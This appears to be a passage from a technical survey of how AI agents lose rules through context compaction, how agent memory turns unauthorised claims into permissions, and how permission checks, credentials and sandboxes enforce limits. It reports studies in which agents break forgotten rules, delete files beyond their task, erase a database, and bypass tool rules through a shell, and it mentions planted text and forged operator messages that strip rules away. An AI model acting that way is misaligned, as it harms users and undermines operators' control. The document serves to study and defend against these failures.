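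Compaction preserved about a quarter of the effect the rule could have had, but it caused only part of the loss. With the full history and the rule in its original place at the top, the model gave the obedient answer 65.1% of the time, which the same formula converts to 36% of the possible effect. Most of the effect was already lost before compaction because the rule was so far back.

Compaction reduced compliance more when the model acted freely with tools. Wang and colleagues tested six rules whose violations were easy to see. Compliance fell from 73.4% when the model had the full history to 31.8% after compaction, barely above the 27.8% for a model that had never received the rule.

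Rules were more likely to survive the later they appeared. With OpenClaw's prompt, rules in the first message of the tool-using runs survived 36% of the time, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. But people tend to put their rules at the start. Calling a rule an important constraint raised its survival from 24% to 38%, and repeating it helped up to a point. Shorter histories helped more. At 10,000 tokens, the best summarizers kept about 90% of the rules in the tool-using runs.

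### What agents do once the rule is gone

Each scenario in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade, so losing the rule would matter immediately. In one, the agent was allowed to email only people inside the company, and the user later asked it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the final tool call had the forbidden effect, so no judge had to interpret the agent's words.

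The main experiment covered seven models and 1,323 episodes across several conditions. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible in the context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. An attacker can also cause the summarizer to leave the rule out by planting text in material the agent reads.

On five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it was still in the compacted context and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. The two groups of episodes might have differed in other ways, so Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is the clearest evidence that omitting the rule itself causes the violations.

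Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came largely from its summaries. When it worked from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the rule in 53% of cases. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer rather than the agent. That is slightly overstated, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranges from 33% to 93% depending on which model acts. Still, a company that switches to a cheaper model to write summaries may lose rules that its main model would have included.

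Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for an organization's own rules and by 6 points for general safety norms. Models refused to disclose a customer's social security number whether or not the context included a rule against it, because they had been trained to refuse. Training doesn't cover a company's own rules, such as the refund agent's limit or a requirement for approval of purchases above $100. Violations of the purchase rule rose by 43 points.

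Chen forced the summaries to be short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of episodes. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. The headline 30% therefore comes from severe compaction. However, repeated compaction can also cause many violations at a gentler setting. In a separate test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

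### Why task scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues found that compaction seemed almost harmless when judged only by task scores. They gave agents long assignments, such as rebuilding a program from scratch, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

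Summaries omitted rules in the same kind of run. In the program-building task, agents were not allowed to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit unoriginal work. The models were instructed to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, yet GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

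Both findings hold because scoring well and following the rules depend on different information. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, and the goal stays the same throughout. The ban on using the internet appeared only in the first message, and an agent that breaks it may still produce a program that passes every test. Salle and colleagues rescored their runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The raw scores stayed level as compactions accumulated, while the new scores fell to 0.28 below the task average in runs with 32 or more compactions. Those runs were also the longest, which gave the agents more time to break a rule, so the decline can't be attributed to compaction alone.

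Instructions survive more often in real conversations than in the artificial tests, but the losses show the same bias. In 44 recorded sessions between programmers and agents, Salle and colleagues identified 269 instructions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Much of the gap between this 81% and the 17% that Wang and colleagues found probably exists because many instructions in the real sessions described the product itself, whereas the artificial rules had little to do with the task.

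An agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In the real sessions, half of the lost instructions never became relevant again. When instructions did become relevant, agents violated 7 of 24 lost ones and 26 of 137 surviving ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The program-building runs were also inconclusive, because in 10 of the 12 runs where Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction. Chen's much larger effect comes from scenarios in which the next request invites the violation. A refund agent is closer to those scenarios than to a programming task, because customers will keep asking for refunds above $100.

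Newer models may write better summaries. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex, and a larger context window means fewer compactions. But none of the three studies of lost rules tested Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's documentation now lists. Tirmazi and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model in those studies, but their test concerned a list of addresses rather than a rule.

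### Keeping the rule in the context

The simplest fix is to put the rule in the system message, a block of instructions written by the operator that many harnesses send with every model call and exclude from compaction. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels and then compacted the context. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, but they rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. The shop should therefore put its $100 limit in the system message. That won't help the supervisor, whose instruction to send nothing arrives mid-session as an ordinary message.

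Developers can also explicitly ask the summarizer to preserve every lasting user constraint and its details. When Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's prompt, the share of constraints that survived in the long chats, the hardest case, rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Even so, the summaries still lost most of the constraints. On Amazon's service, a custom prompt completely replaces the default one, so developers have to ask again for everything else they want to keep.

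A more reliable approach is what Chen calls constraint pinning, in which the harness stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. Developers can build something similar with existing tools, since Anthropic lets them pause after a compaction and add messages before the model continues.

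Pinning only works for a rule that the harness can quote, so it can't preserve an unstated expectation. It also doesn't establish who has the authority to change the rule. When Chen added a recent message, falsely attributed to the operator, that cancelled the policy, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as an operator rule that nothing in the conversation could override only reduced this to 10%.

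Wang and colleagues used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find the rules that need pinning. It reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's previous reply and the current list of rules, and decides whether the user has stated something that should apply for the rest of the session. If so, it writes the rule in one sentence and adds it to the list, which the harness appends after each summary. The model found between 90% and 95% of the rules in the three scenarios, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took less than 13 seconds, even in chats with hundreds of turns.

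The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, which matter most for an agent that can delete data, and missed about 12% of them. It reads only users' messages, so it will miss a policy that the agent finds in a document. It adds new rules and skips duplicates but doesn't remove old rules, so if the supervisor raises the refund limit from $100 to $150, both figures may end up on the list.

All of these methods return the rule to the context, but the model can still break it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions just after the user had repeated the rule. For an action as hard to reverse as a payment, the harness also needs code that blocks the call, whatever the context contains.

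## What agents remember between sessions and how that memory goes wrong

A false note in persistent memory can cause harm for months because the harness keeps putting it back into the context, whereas an instruction lost in compaction usually causes harm within one session.

In March, a customer emails the shop about a late delivery and mentions that someone on the phone promised refunds of up to $500. The refund agent resolves the delivery problem and saves a note: "This customer may receive up to $500." Five weeks later, the customer asks for a $380 refund on a coffee grinder. The harness fetches the note, and the model treats it as an exception to the $100 limit. If no code enforces the limit, the agent pays without approval. Even if the customer reported the phone call honestly, nobody with the authority to raise the limit had raised it.

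### The life of a stored item

Agents store records of past events, facts, people's preferences, and procedures that worked before. The simplest form is a plain-text notes file, which the harness loads into the context, often in full. Claude Code, for instance, reads memory files that apply to a project, a user or a whole organisation. A searchable store holds many short items. The harness converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current request, and fetches the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. A structured record has named fields, such as customer, refund limit, approver and expiry date, so ordinary code can look it up and check it. In such a record, the $500 note would have had an empty approver field.

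In many systems, a model reads the conversation and saves what seems worth keeping as short statements. It may later update these statements, delete some or merge several into one, which researchers call consolidation. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

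The survey covers 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 with validation, which means checking where a new item came from and whether its source had the authority to say it. Ding and colleagues argue that a new item should be validated before the agent can use it, but the $500 note was written and then retrieved without that check.

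### How a claim becomes a permission

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often memory systems make this mistake in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. In one history of each pair, the user states something directly, such as a home city or a preference. In the other, the same statement comes from a source that can't authorise its use, such as a third party's report or a suggestion the user never accepted. Seven models then condensed each history into memories, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

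The systems saved 17.8% of the unauthorised claims as accepted facts or rules. This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The systems left out 74% of the claims and kept only 8.2% with their origin or uncertainty intact, so about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they saved had lost that qualification. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of saving unauthorised claims as facts or rules, at 5.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 30.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because it saved so little, and it also lost nearly half of the facts that users had stated themselves.

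Zhan and colleagues then gave models a finished memory and a later task that depended on it. A program checked whether the model made an exact tool call, which the source either permitted or didn't.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, worded to include its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
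| The claim and a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models acted about equally often whether or not they should have, because nothing in the memory distinguished the two cases. The general warning only made them act less often. Only the label stopped most of the unauthorised actions without reducing useful work.

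Those labels were correct by design, so the researchers also tried automatic ones. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and code labelled the memory by whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the system still completed about 40% of authorised tasks. That share is low partly because the system had never saved many of the facts it needed, and labels cannot replace missing facts.

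This labelling scheme would not automatically protect the shop. It treats anything in a user's message as authorised, and a harness may well pass the customer's email to the model as a user's message. The $500 claim would then get the highest label. The shop needs to pass customer email as tool output, or use a finer rule that lets customers state their own preferences but not set refund limits.

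### When a true fact goes stale

A note can be accurate and authorised when the agent writes it but wrong a month later. If the store keeps both the old and the new fact, a search by meaning may return either, since both match the question.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to learn which tool worked for each kind of task. Partway through, the correct choices reversed without notice. During the reversal, an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time. An agent that kept every memory active succeeded only 21.0% of the time, because it kept repeating choices that had worked before. The paper's system, also called TEPA, withdraws contradicted memories and succeeded 95.0% of the time.

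TEPA files each memory under a key that says what it is about, such as "customer 812, delivery address". It counts the observations that support the memory (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the memory still holds:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a memory when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would react too slowly, because a memory with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions before q dropped below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws a memory if there have been at least three recent attempts and fewer than 34% of them succeeded. Withdrawn memories stay in an archive, where people can inspect them but the agent can't retrieve them.

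Simple programs made the choices in this simulation, so it shows the effect of the memory rule but not how a language model would weigh old and new facts. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right when the store kept everything and 89.0% with TEPA, but keeping only the newest value for each key did equally well. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4%. When user preferences changed, a more elaborate version of TEPA did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

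Failed attempts would be a poor way for the refund agent to discover a new policy, since each one could be a wrong payment. When the shop changes a limit, it should immediately replace the value stored in the agent's memory. A better option is for the agent to leave limits out of memory and read them from the shop's policy database each time.

### When more memory makes an agent worse

An agent's memory can become faulty even when the experience it draws on is accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved all 19.

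Choosing puzzles with perfect scores may exaggerate the drop. A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts. On these, the model's average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, which is probably a better estimate of the damage.

The researchers also let a programming agent manage its own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. They ran it with four models and measured accuracy on the same kind of puzzle:

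| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead at the end. GPT-5.5 had little to gain and finished ten points lower than it would have without memory.

Most of the harm came from rewriting. In another experiment with GPT-5.4, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the original records and wrote no lessons. The rewritten lessons often mixed different kinds of task or lost the conditions under which they applied. A refund agent could lose the $30 limit, for example, by shortening "refund cracked items under $30 without a return" to "refund cracked items without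 a return".

Original records also did well on more practical tasks. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with full records of earlier tasks. With four versions of condensed lessons, it completed between 58% and 85%. But full records take up more of the context, so each model call costs more, and they can't accumulate forever. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the originals and condensing them selectively, instead of after every interaction. An operator can then use the originals to rewrite a bad lesson.

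### Fetching the wrong item, or someone else's

A search by meaning doesn't check whom an item concerns. If two customers named Martin both complained about a grinder, a request from one may bring up a note about the other. The model could then offer the wrong refund or reveal the other Martin's address. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study called MemLeak, which traced disclosures between users to shared searches of this kind that returned one user's entries for another's request.

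The harness can prevent the simple case with code that filters by the customer's account number before searching. Filtering is less effective once the agent has turned one person's data into a general lesson. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent helps a scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the methods that work in a playbook for the whole research group. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's answer reveals the scientist's unpublished work. The entry no longer looks like private data, so the system has to restrict what it merges as well as what it retrieves. Ding and colleagues propose a rule that no operation may silently widen the set of people or tasks an item can be used for. They found that the usual retrieval benchmarks don't test for this, because an agent gets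 full marks for retrieving a correct fact even if it wasn't allowed to access it.

### Where a safeguard would have stopped the $500 note

The shop had several chances to stop the $380 payment, starting when the agent first tried to save the note.

| Step | Safeguard | Effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Only staff can save refund limits | The harness rejects the note or sends it to a person |
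| Writing | The harness attaches the source | The store records a customer's unconfirmed claim |
| Merging | A merged item keeps the lowest authority among its sources | The claim stays unconfirmed in any later summary |
| Storage | Claims about money expire after 14 days | The note has lapsed before the second request |
| Retrieval | Payment decisions use only current, authorised items | The model never receives the claim as a permission |
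| Action | Code compares the refund with the policy database | The payment waits for approval, whatever the note says |

Restricting who can write to memory is the strongest protection for the few facts that grant authority, such as limits, exemptions and bank details. The same restriction would be too strict for everything else, because an agent that needed permission to note a delivery preference would remember very little.

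Provenance is the record of where a fact came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists what the harness should record with each write: the passages the item came from, their trust labels, the writer's identity, the item's own authority and the result of any check. The harness has to attach this information itself. If it accepts a statement of origin found in the text, a customer can make a message appear to have the refunds team's approval by writing "approved by the refunds team". In the paper's test software, the record for each write or merge took a median of about 15 microseconds to produce and used about half a kilobyte of storage. Judging how much authority an item deserves can require an extra model call, which adds far more overhead.

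Labels can also spread too far. If a merged summary takes the lowest authority among its sources, one customer's email makes the whole summary untrusted, including facts staff had confirmed. Summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

Expiry dates need no judgement from the model, so they are dependable but crude. The harness expires a fact on the set date whether it became false on the second day or would have stayed true for years. Expiry dates suit facts with a natural end, such as a promotion or an open complaint, but a note about a permanent allergy should not have one.

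Versioned memory keeps the old value, with its dates, whenever the agent changes an item. Staff can then see what the agent's memory contained on the day of a decision and restore an earlier value if an update was wrong. If the store overwrote items, they could examine only the latest text. Versioning doesn't prevent bad notes from entering memory.

### Deleting a bad item and everything made from it

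By the time the shop discovers the $500 note, the agent may have used it to write other items. It might have added "entitled to higher refunds" to the customer's profile and recorded a general lesson that long-standing customers can receive up to $500. Deleting the original note doesn't remove either of these.

Many systems forget an old item only by lowering its search rank, so it comes up less often but the right question can still retrieve it. ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but Ding and colleagues note that removing the same information from past chats, files and connected apps takes separate steps. They also cite MEME, a benchmark that tests whether a change to one entry reaches the entries that depend on it. The memory systems it tested scored 3% on one such task and 1% on another.

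To delete a bad note completely, the harness needs links from each stored item to everything made from it. It follows these links and first takes everything derived from the note out of retrieval, so that the agent can't act on it during the repair. It then rebuilds each derived item from its remaining sources and checks the result before putting it back. If an earlier merge didn't record its sources, the harness will miss the merged item and anything made from it.

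Deletion can also conflict with versioning. A permanent history of every change helps investigators, but a customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased. Operators therefore need a way to remove the content of old versions.

### Undoing what a bad memory caused

Cleaning up the memory store doesn't recover the $380. Only 27 of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents* offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after memory had been corrupted, or what it cost. Ding and colleagues call their collection a map of the field, not a complete count. But they searched specifically for work on rollback and recovery, so the low number probably isn't because they looked in the wrong places.

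The 27 works cover three different operations:

- Internal-state rollback restores the memory, for instance by bringing back the customer's profile as it stood before the note. Restoring a checkpoint of the agent may not achieve this, since notes can sit in a separate store.
- Workflow rollback deals with a task that stopped partway. If the agent had marked the grinder as refunded but not yet paid, the harness would set the order back to its earlier status.
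- External-effect rollback tries to reverse something that has already happened outside the system, such as the payment to the customer's bank.

Reversing a payment is the hardest of these and matters most to the shop. Ding and colleagues think their total almost certainly overstates how many works can reverse an external effect.

The shop has to find out which refunds depended on the note before it can reverse any of them. The payment log contains only amounts and dates, and the model retained nothing from the call. The note may have changed since, or may exist only as part of a general lesson that has affected hundreds of customers. If the harness saved the identifier and version of every memory item in the context each time it issued a refund, a single query would list the refunds to review. Nobody can reliably reconstruct that information later, so the harness has to record it when it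 acts. Without that record, staff may have to go through every refund since March.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much links between memory items and their sources help in tracing faults. They ran 240 scripted sequences through their test software and planted faults in 120 of them, including merges that lost a memory's source. A program that worked backwards through the full records found the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. It found the step in 48.3% without the links and in 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so the success rate will probably be lower with live agents.

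The links show which items were in the model's context, but not whether they affected its decision. Some refunds on the list would have been issued without the note, for instance because they were under $100, and a person still has to separate them from the ones the note caused.

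## Permissions, policy rules and sandboxes

Money moves only when the harness runs a refund call, so code at that point can enforce the $100 limit in every case, whether the refund agent forgets the limit, overlooks it or makes an exception for a customer.

Many rules are never enforced by such code. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for programming agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its context.

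Without a check, a violation may also go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline agent whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that airline policy forbade. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

### A refund call, step by step

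When the model proposes a $140 refund for the coffee machine, the harness takes four steps before any money moves:

1. It parses the call. The tool must exist, the required arguments must be present and the amount must be a number.
2. It identifies the target. It fetches the order from the shop's database and confirms that it belongs to the customer whose case is open. It doesn't rely on the customer's email or the model's explanation for these facts.
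3. It matches the rules. It selects those that cover the refund tool and evaluates them against the arguments and the order record.
4. It allows the call, denies it with a reason, or asks a person and holds the call until they answer.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies rules forbidding a call before rules allowing it, so a call that matches both is blocked. The system also blocks any call that no rule matches, so if the shop adds a tool, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. By default, the agent receives an explanation when a call is blocked and can try something else.

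*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, pauses the transfer so the user can review it. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider. Reconsidering gives a weaker guarantee than the other options because it leaves the decision with the model.

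The check itself can fail, for instance because the order database is down. LeanGuard, a system for customer-service and similar agents, refuses the call in that case (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *LEANGUARD*). The airline checks let the call through so that a bug in a check doesn't block legitimate work. Refusing is safer for payments, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund.

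### What the $100 rule misses

A first version of the shop's rule might look like this, with the harness acting on the first line that applies:

```
on issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = shop_database.find(order_id)
    deny  if order is missing or belongs to another customer
    deny  if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded
    ask   if amount > 100
    allow otherwise
```

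The $140 refund waits for approval, as it should. But if the agent refunds $60 for a cracked lid in the morning and another $60 for a cracked jug in the afternoon, each call is below the limit, so the shop pays $120 without approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, because the customer may have sent two complaints.

Currency causes a different error. If a British customer paid £90, the code compares 90 with 100 and allows a full refund, which is worth $117 at $1.30 to the pound. The code would also needlessly hold a refund of 9,000 yen for approval, though it is worth only $60 at 150 yen to the dollar.

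A second version fixes both problems:

```
on issue_refund(order_id, amount, currency):
    order = shop_database.find(order_id)
    total = order.refunded + order.refunds_in_progress + amount
    deny  if order is missing or belongs to another customer
    deny  if currency != order.currency
    deny  if amount <= 0 or total > order.paid
    ask   if in_dollars(total, currency) > 100
    allow otherwise
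```

The total includes refunds in progress because the agent might start a second refund before the database shows the first. LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before the tool runs. If the payment service never confirms the outcome, the reservation still counts towards any limit.

The new rule still allows three $60 refunds on three orders from the same customer. The shop has to decide whether those should count as one refund. The rule also allows a $60 refund for a lid that arrived intact. No database records the lid's condition, so a model or a person has to judge it.

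LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof assumes that the records are accurate and that every consequential call passes through the check. It also can't show that a rule expresses what the company meant. For example, LeanGuard could enforce the first version of the refund rule perfectly and still let the split refund through.

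### Limiting what a credential can do

A credential is a secret, such as a password or access token, that a service accepts as proof of authority. The service enforces the credential's limits, so they hold even if the harness has a bug or the agent reaches the service by another route.

The shop can limit its agent's token by action, so that the agent can read orders and create refunds but can't change bank details or delete customers. If the payment service offers only a general permission to issue refunds, the harness still has to check the amount. The shop can also limit the token by environment, so that a token for the test system doesn't work on the live one. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, which had no such limit.

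A time limit makes the token expire, perhaps when the customer's case closes. This prevents the agent from reusing the token in a later case, but it does little against a fast mistake. At the company PocketOS, an agent with an overly broad token erased the production database in nine seconds.

Default settings often leave developers to check the arguments an agent passes to a tool. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use. None checked argument values by default, so a developer who only enables a refund tool has set no limit on the refund amount.

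Single-use tokens can also fail to stop an agent from repeating an action. If the harness retries a task or resumes it after a crash, it may get a new token and carry out the same approved action again. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens has to store each approval outside the model's context and count how often the agent has used it.

### Why a general shell defeats rules for named tools

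A shell is a tool that runs any command the agent writes. If the refund agent has a shell, internet access and a file containing the payment token, it can send a request straight to the payment service without calling `issue_refund`, so the rule on that tool never runs.

This kind of gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. For example, a harness blocked an agent from opening a file with the reading tool, but the agent could still print it with a shell command.

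Many harnesses try to close the gap with filters that check the text of each command, but such filters contributed to another 52 reports, some of which may overlap with the 77. To prevent deletion, a filter has to recognise the usual delete command, its alternatives, the delete option of a search program and equivalent Python code. A harmless-looking command can also have almost any effect. For example, building a software project runs whatever scripts its components contain.

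LeanGuard refuses commands whose effects it can't determine, which is safe but rules out most uses of a shell. The shop can leave out the shell because answering customers doesn't require one. A programming agent needs a shell, so its limits have to apply to what a command does when it runs.

### What a sandbox confines

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever command started it. It can combine several boundaries:

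| Boundary | What it confines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate file system | Changes to files, which stay in a copy or a staging area | Requests to outside services, and reading any file it exposes |
| Container | Programs, and the files and processes visible to them | Any folder, credential or service the operator shares with it |
| Network limit | Which outside services a program can contact | What the program does at a permitted service |

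The refund agent needs access to the order database and the payment service. A sandbox can block its access to the payroll files and other websites, but it can't distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one.

For programming agents, the main difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundary. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project folder, such as damage to system files or leaked secrets. A sandbox limited to the project folder could have prevented much of that harm, but not damage to files inside the folder. A tight sandbox also blocks legitimate work, including test suites and builds that need files elsewhere on the computer.

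In a comparison of six leading harnesses, two ran shell commands in a sandbox by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Three left the sandbox off until the user enabled it, and one had no sandbox. Repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox led some users to turn it off altogether.

The YoloFS file system lets an agent change files freely but holds the changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It prompts the user for permission when the agent tries to access sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less often with it.

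### What agents do when nothing stops them

Permissions would matter less if agents kept to their task without being told to. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 500 harmless tasks with the agents' permission checks turned off. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the company's production passwords. An agent that deletes the backup completes the task but also does something the user never authorised.

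Each task contained actions that were clearly out of bounds, and software recorded the agent's commands, tool calls and file changes. A run counted as overeager if the agent took at least one of those actions. The study covered about 7,500 runs with four programming agents and six models, three of which ran in every agent:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
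| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same Claude model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in one agent and 1.1% in another, so the software around the model made a large difference. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the way it asks before continuing, but the agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

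The true rates are probably somewhat lower. When people reviewed 50 of the runs, they agreed with 19 of the software's 25 flags and found no cases it had missed. The six disagreements were all in one category of task, where an empty folder could trigger a test.

Agents overstepped less often when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. In a separate set of 76 tasks, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included this passage, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the main benchmark, where the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features of each task, the effect was only about three percentage points.

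A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Its method searches for scenarios that bring out the behaviour, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary work.

These results favour basing permissions on the task. A rule that let the agent delete only files it had created or the user had named would have saved the password backup, while a rule allowing deletion anywhere in the project folder would not. Under the stricter rule, the agent would also have had to ask about the junk files.

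### What enforcement blocks and what it costs

Several groups have measured both the harm that rules prevent and the useful work that agents lose:

| System and test | Harm without rules | Harm with rules | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, office and personal tasks | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | About the same |
| AgentSpec, simulated household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out | 0% | 58.6% to 54.3% |
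| LeanGuard, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls take effect | 0 | 72.7% to 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only access in seven fields | 57.9% of direct attacks succeed | 5.9% | 53.1% to 12.5% |

Most of these tests involve hostile or dangerous instructions, so they can't show how often rules would prevent an agent's own mistakes. The LeanGuard customer-service test comes closest to measuring this, because its agents broke the rules while trying to help ordinary simulated customers. The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of the harm prevented. LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls over two sets of runs, but many were malformed, repeated or merely made too early. Unguarded agents had completed only 33 forbidden changes that the researchers could identify.

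Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe programs written by a programming agent. By their counts, its rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. Excluding 58 programs that turned out not to contain the relevant flaw raises the share to 91%.

Withholding permissions that the work requires makes agents less useful. In the read-only test, agents had no permission to make changes, and the share of harmless tasks they completed fell by about three-quarters. But in telecoms, where the harmless tasks rarely needed changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%, while the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

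Rules can also raise task success. When Reddy and colleagues added four checks to their airline agent, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs showed nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test. When a check blocked a forbidden cancellation, the booking stayed intact and the agent had another chance to handle the request correctly.

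Almost all the gain for the smaller model came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage check was wrong 40 of the 42 times it blocked one. In a retail test, where the tools already enforced their own policies, extra checks didn't improve results. An operator should review what each rule blocks and remove rules that mostly stop legitimate work.

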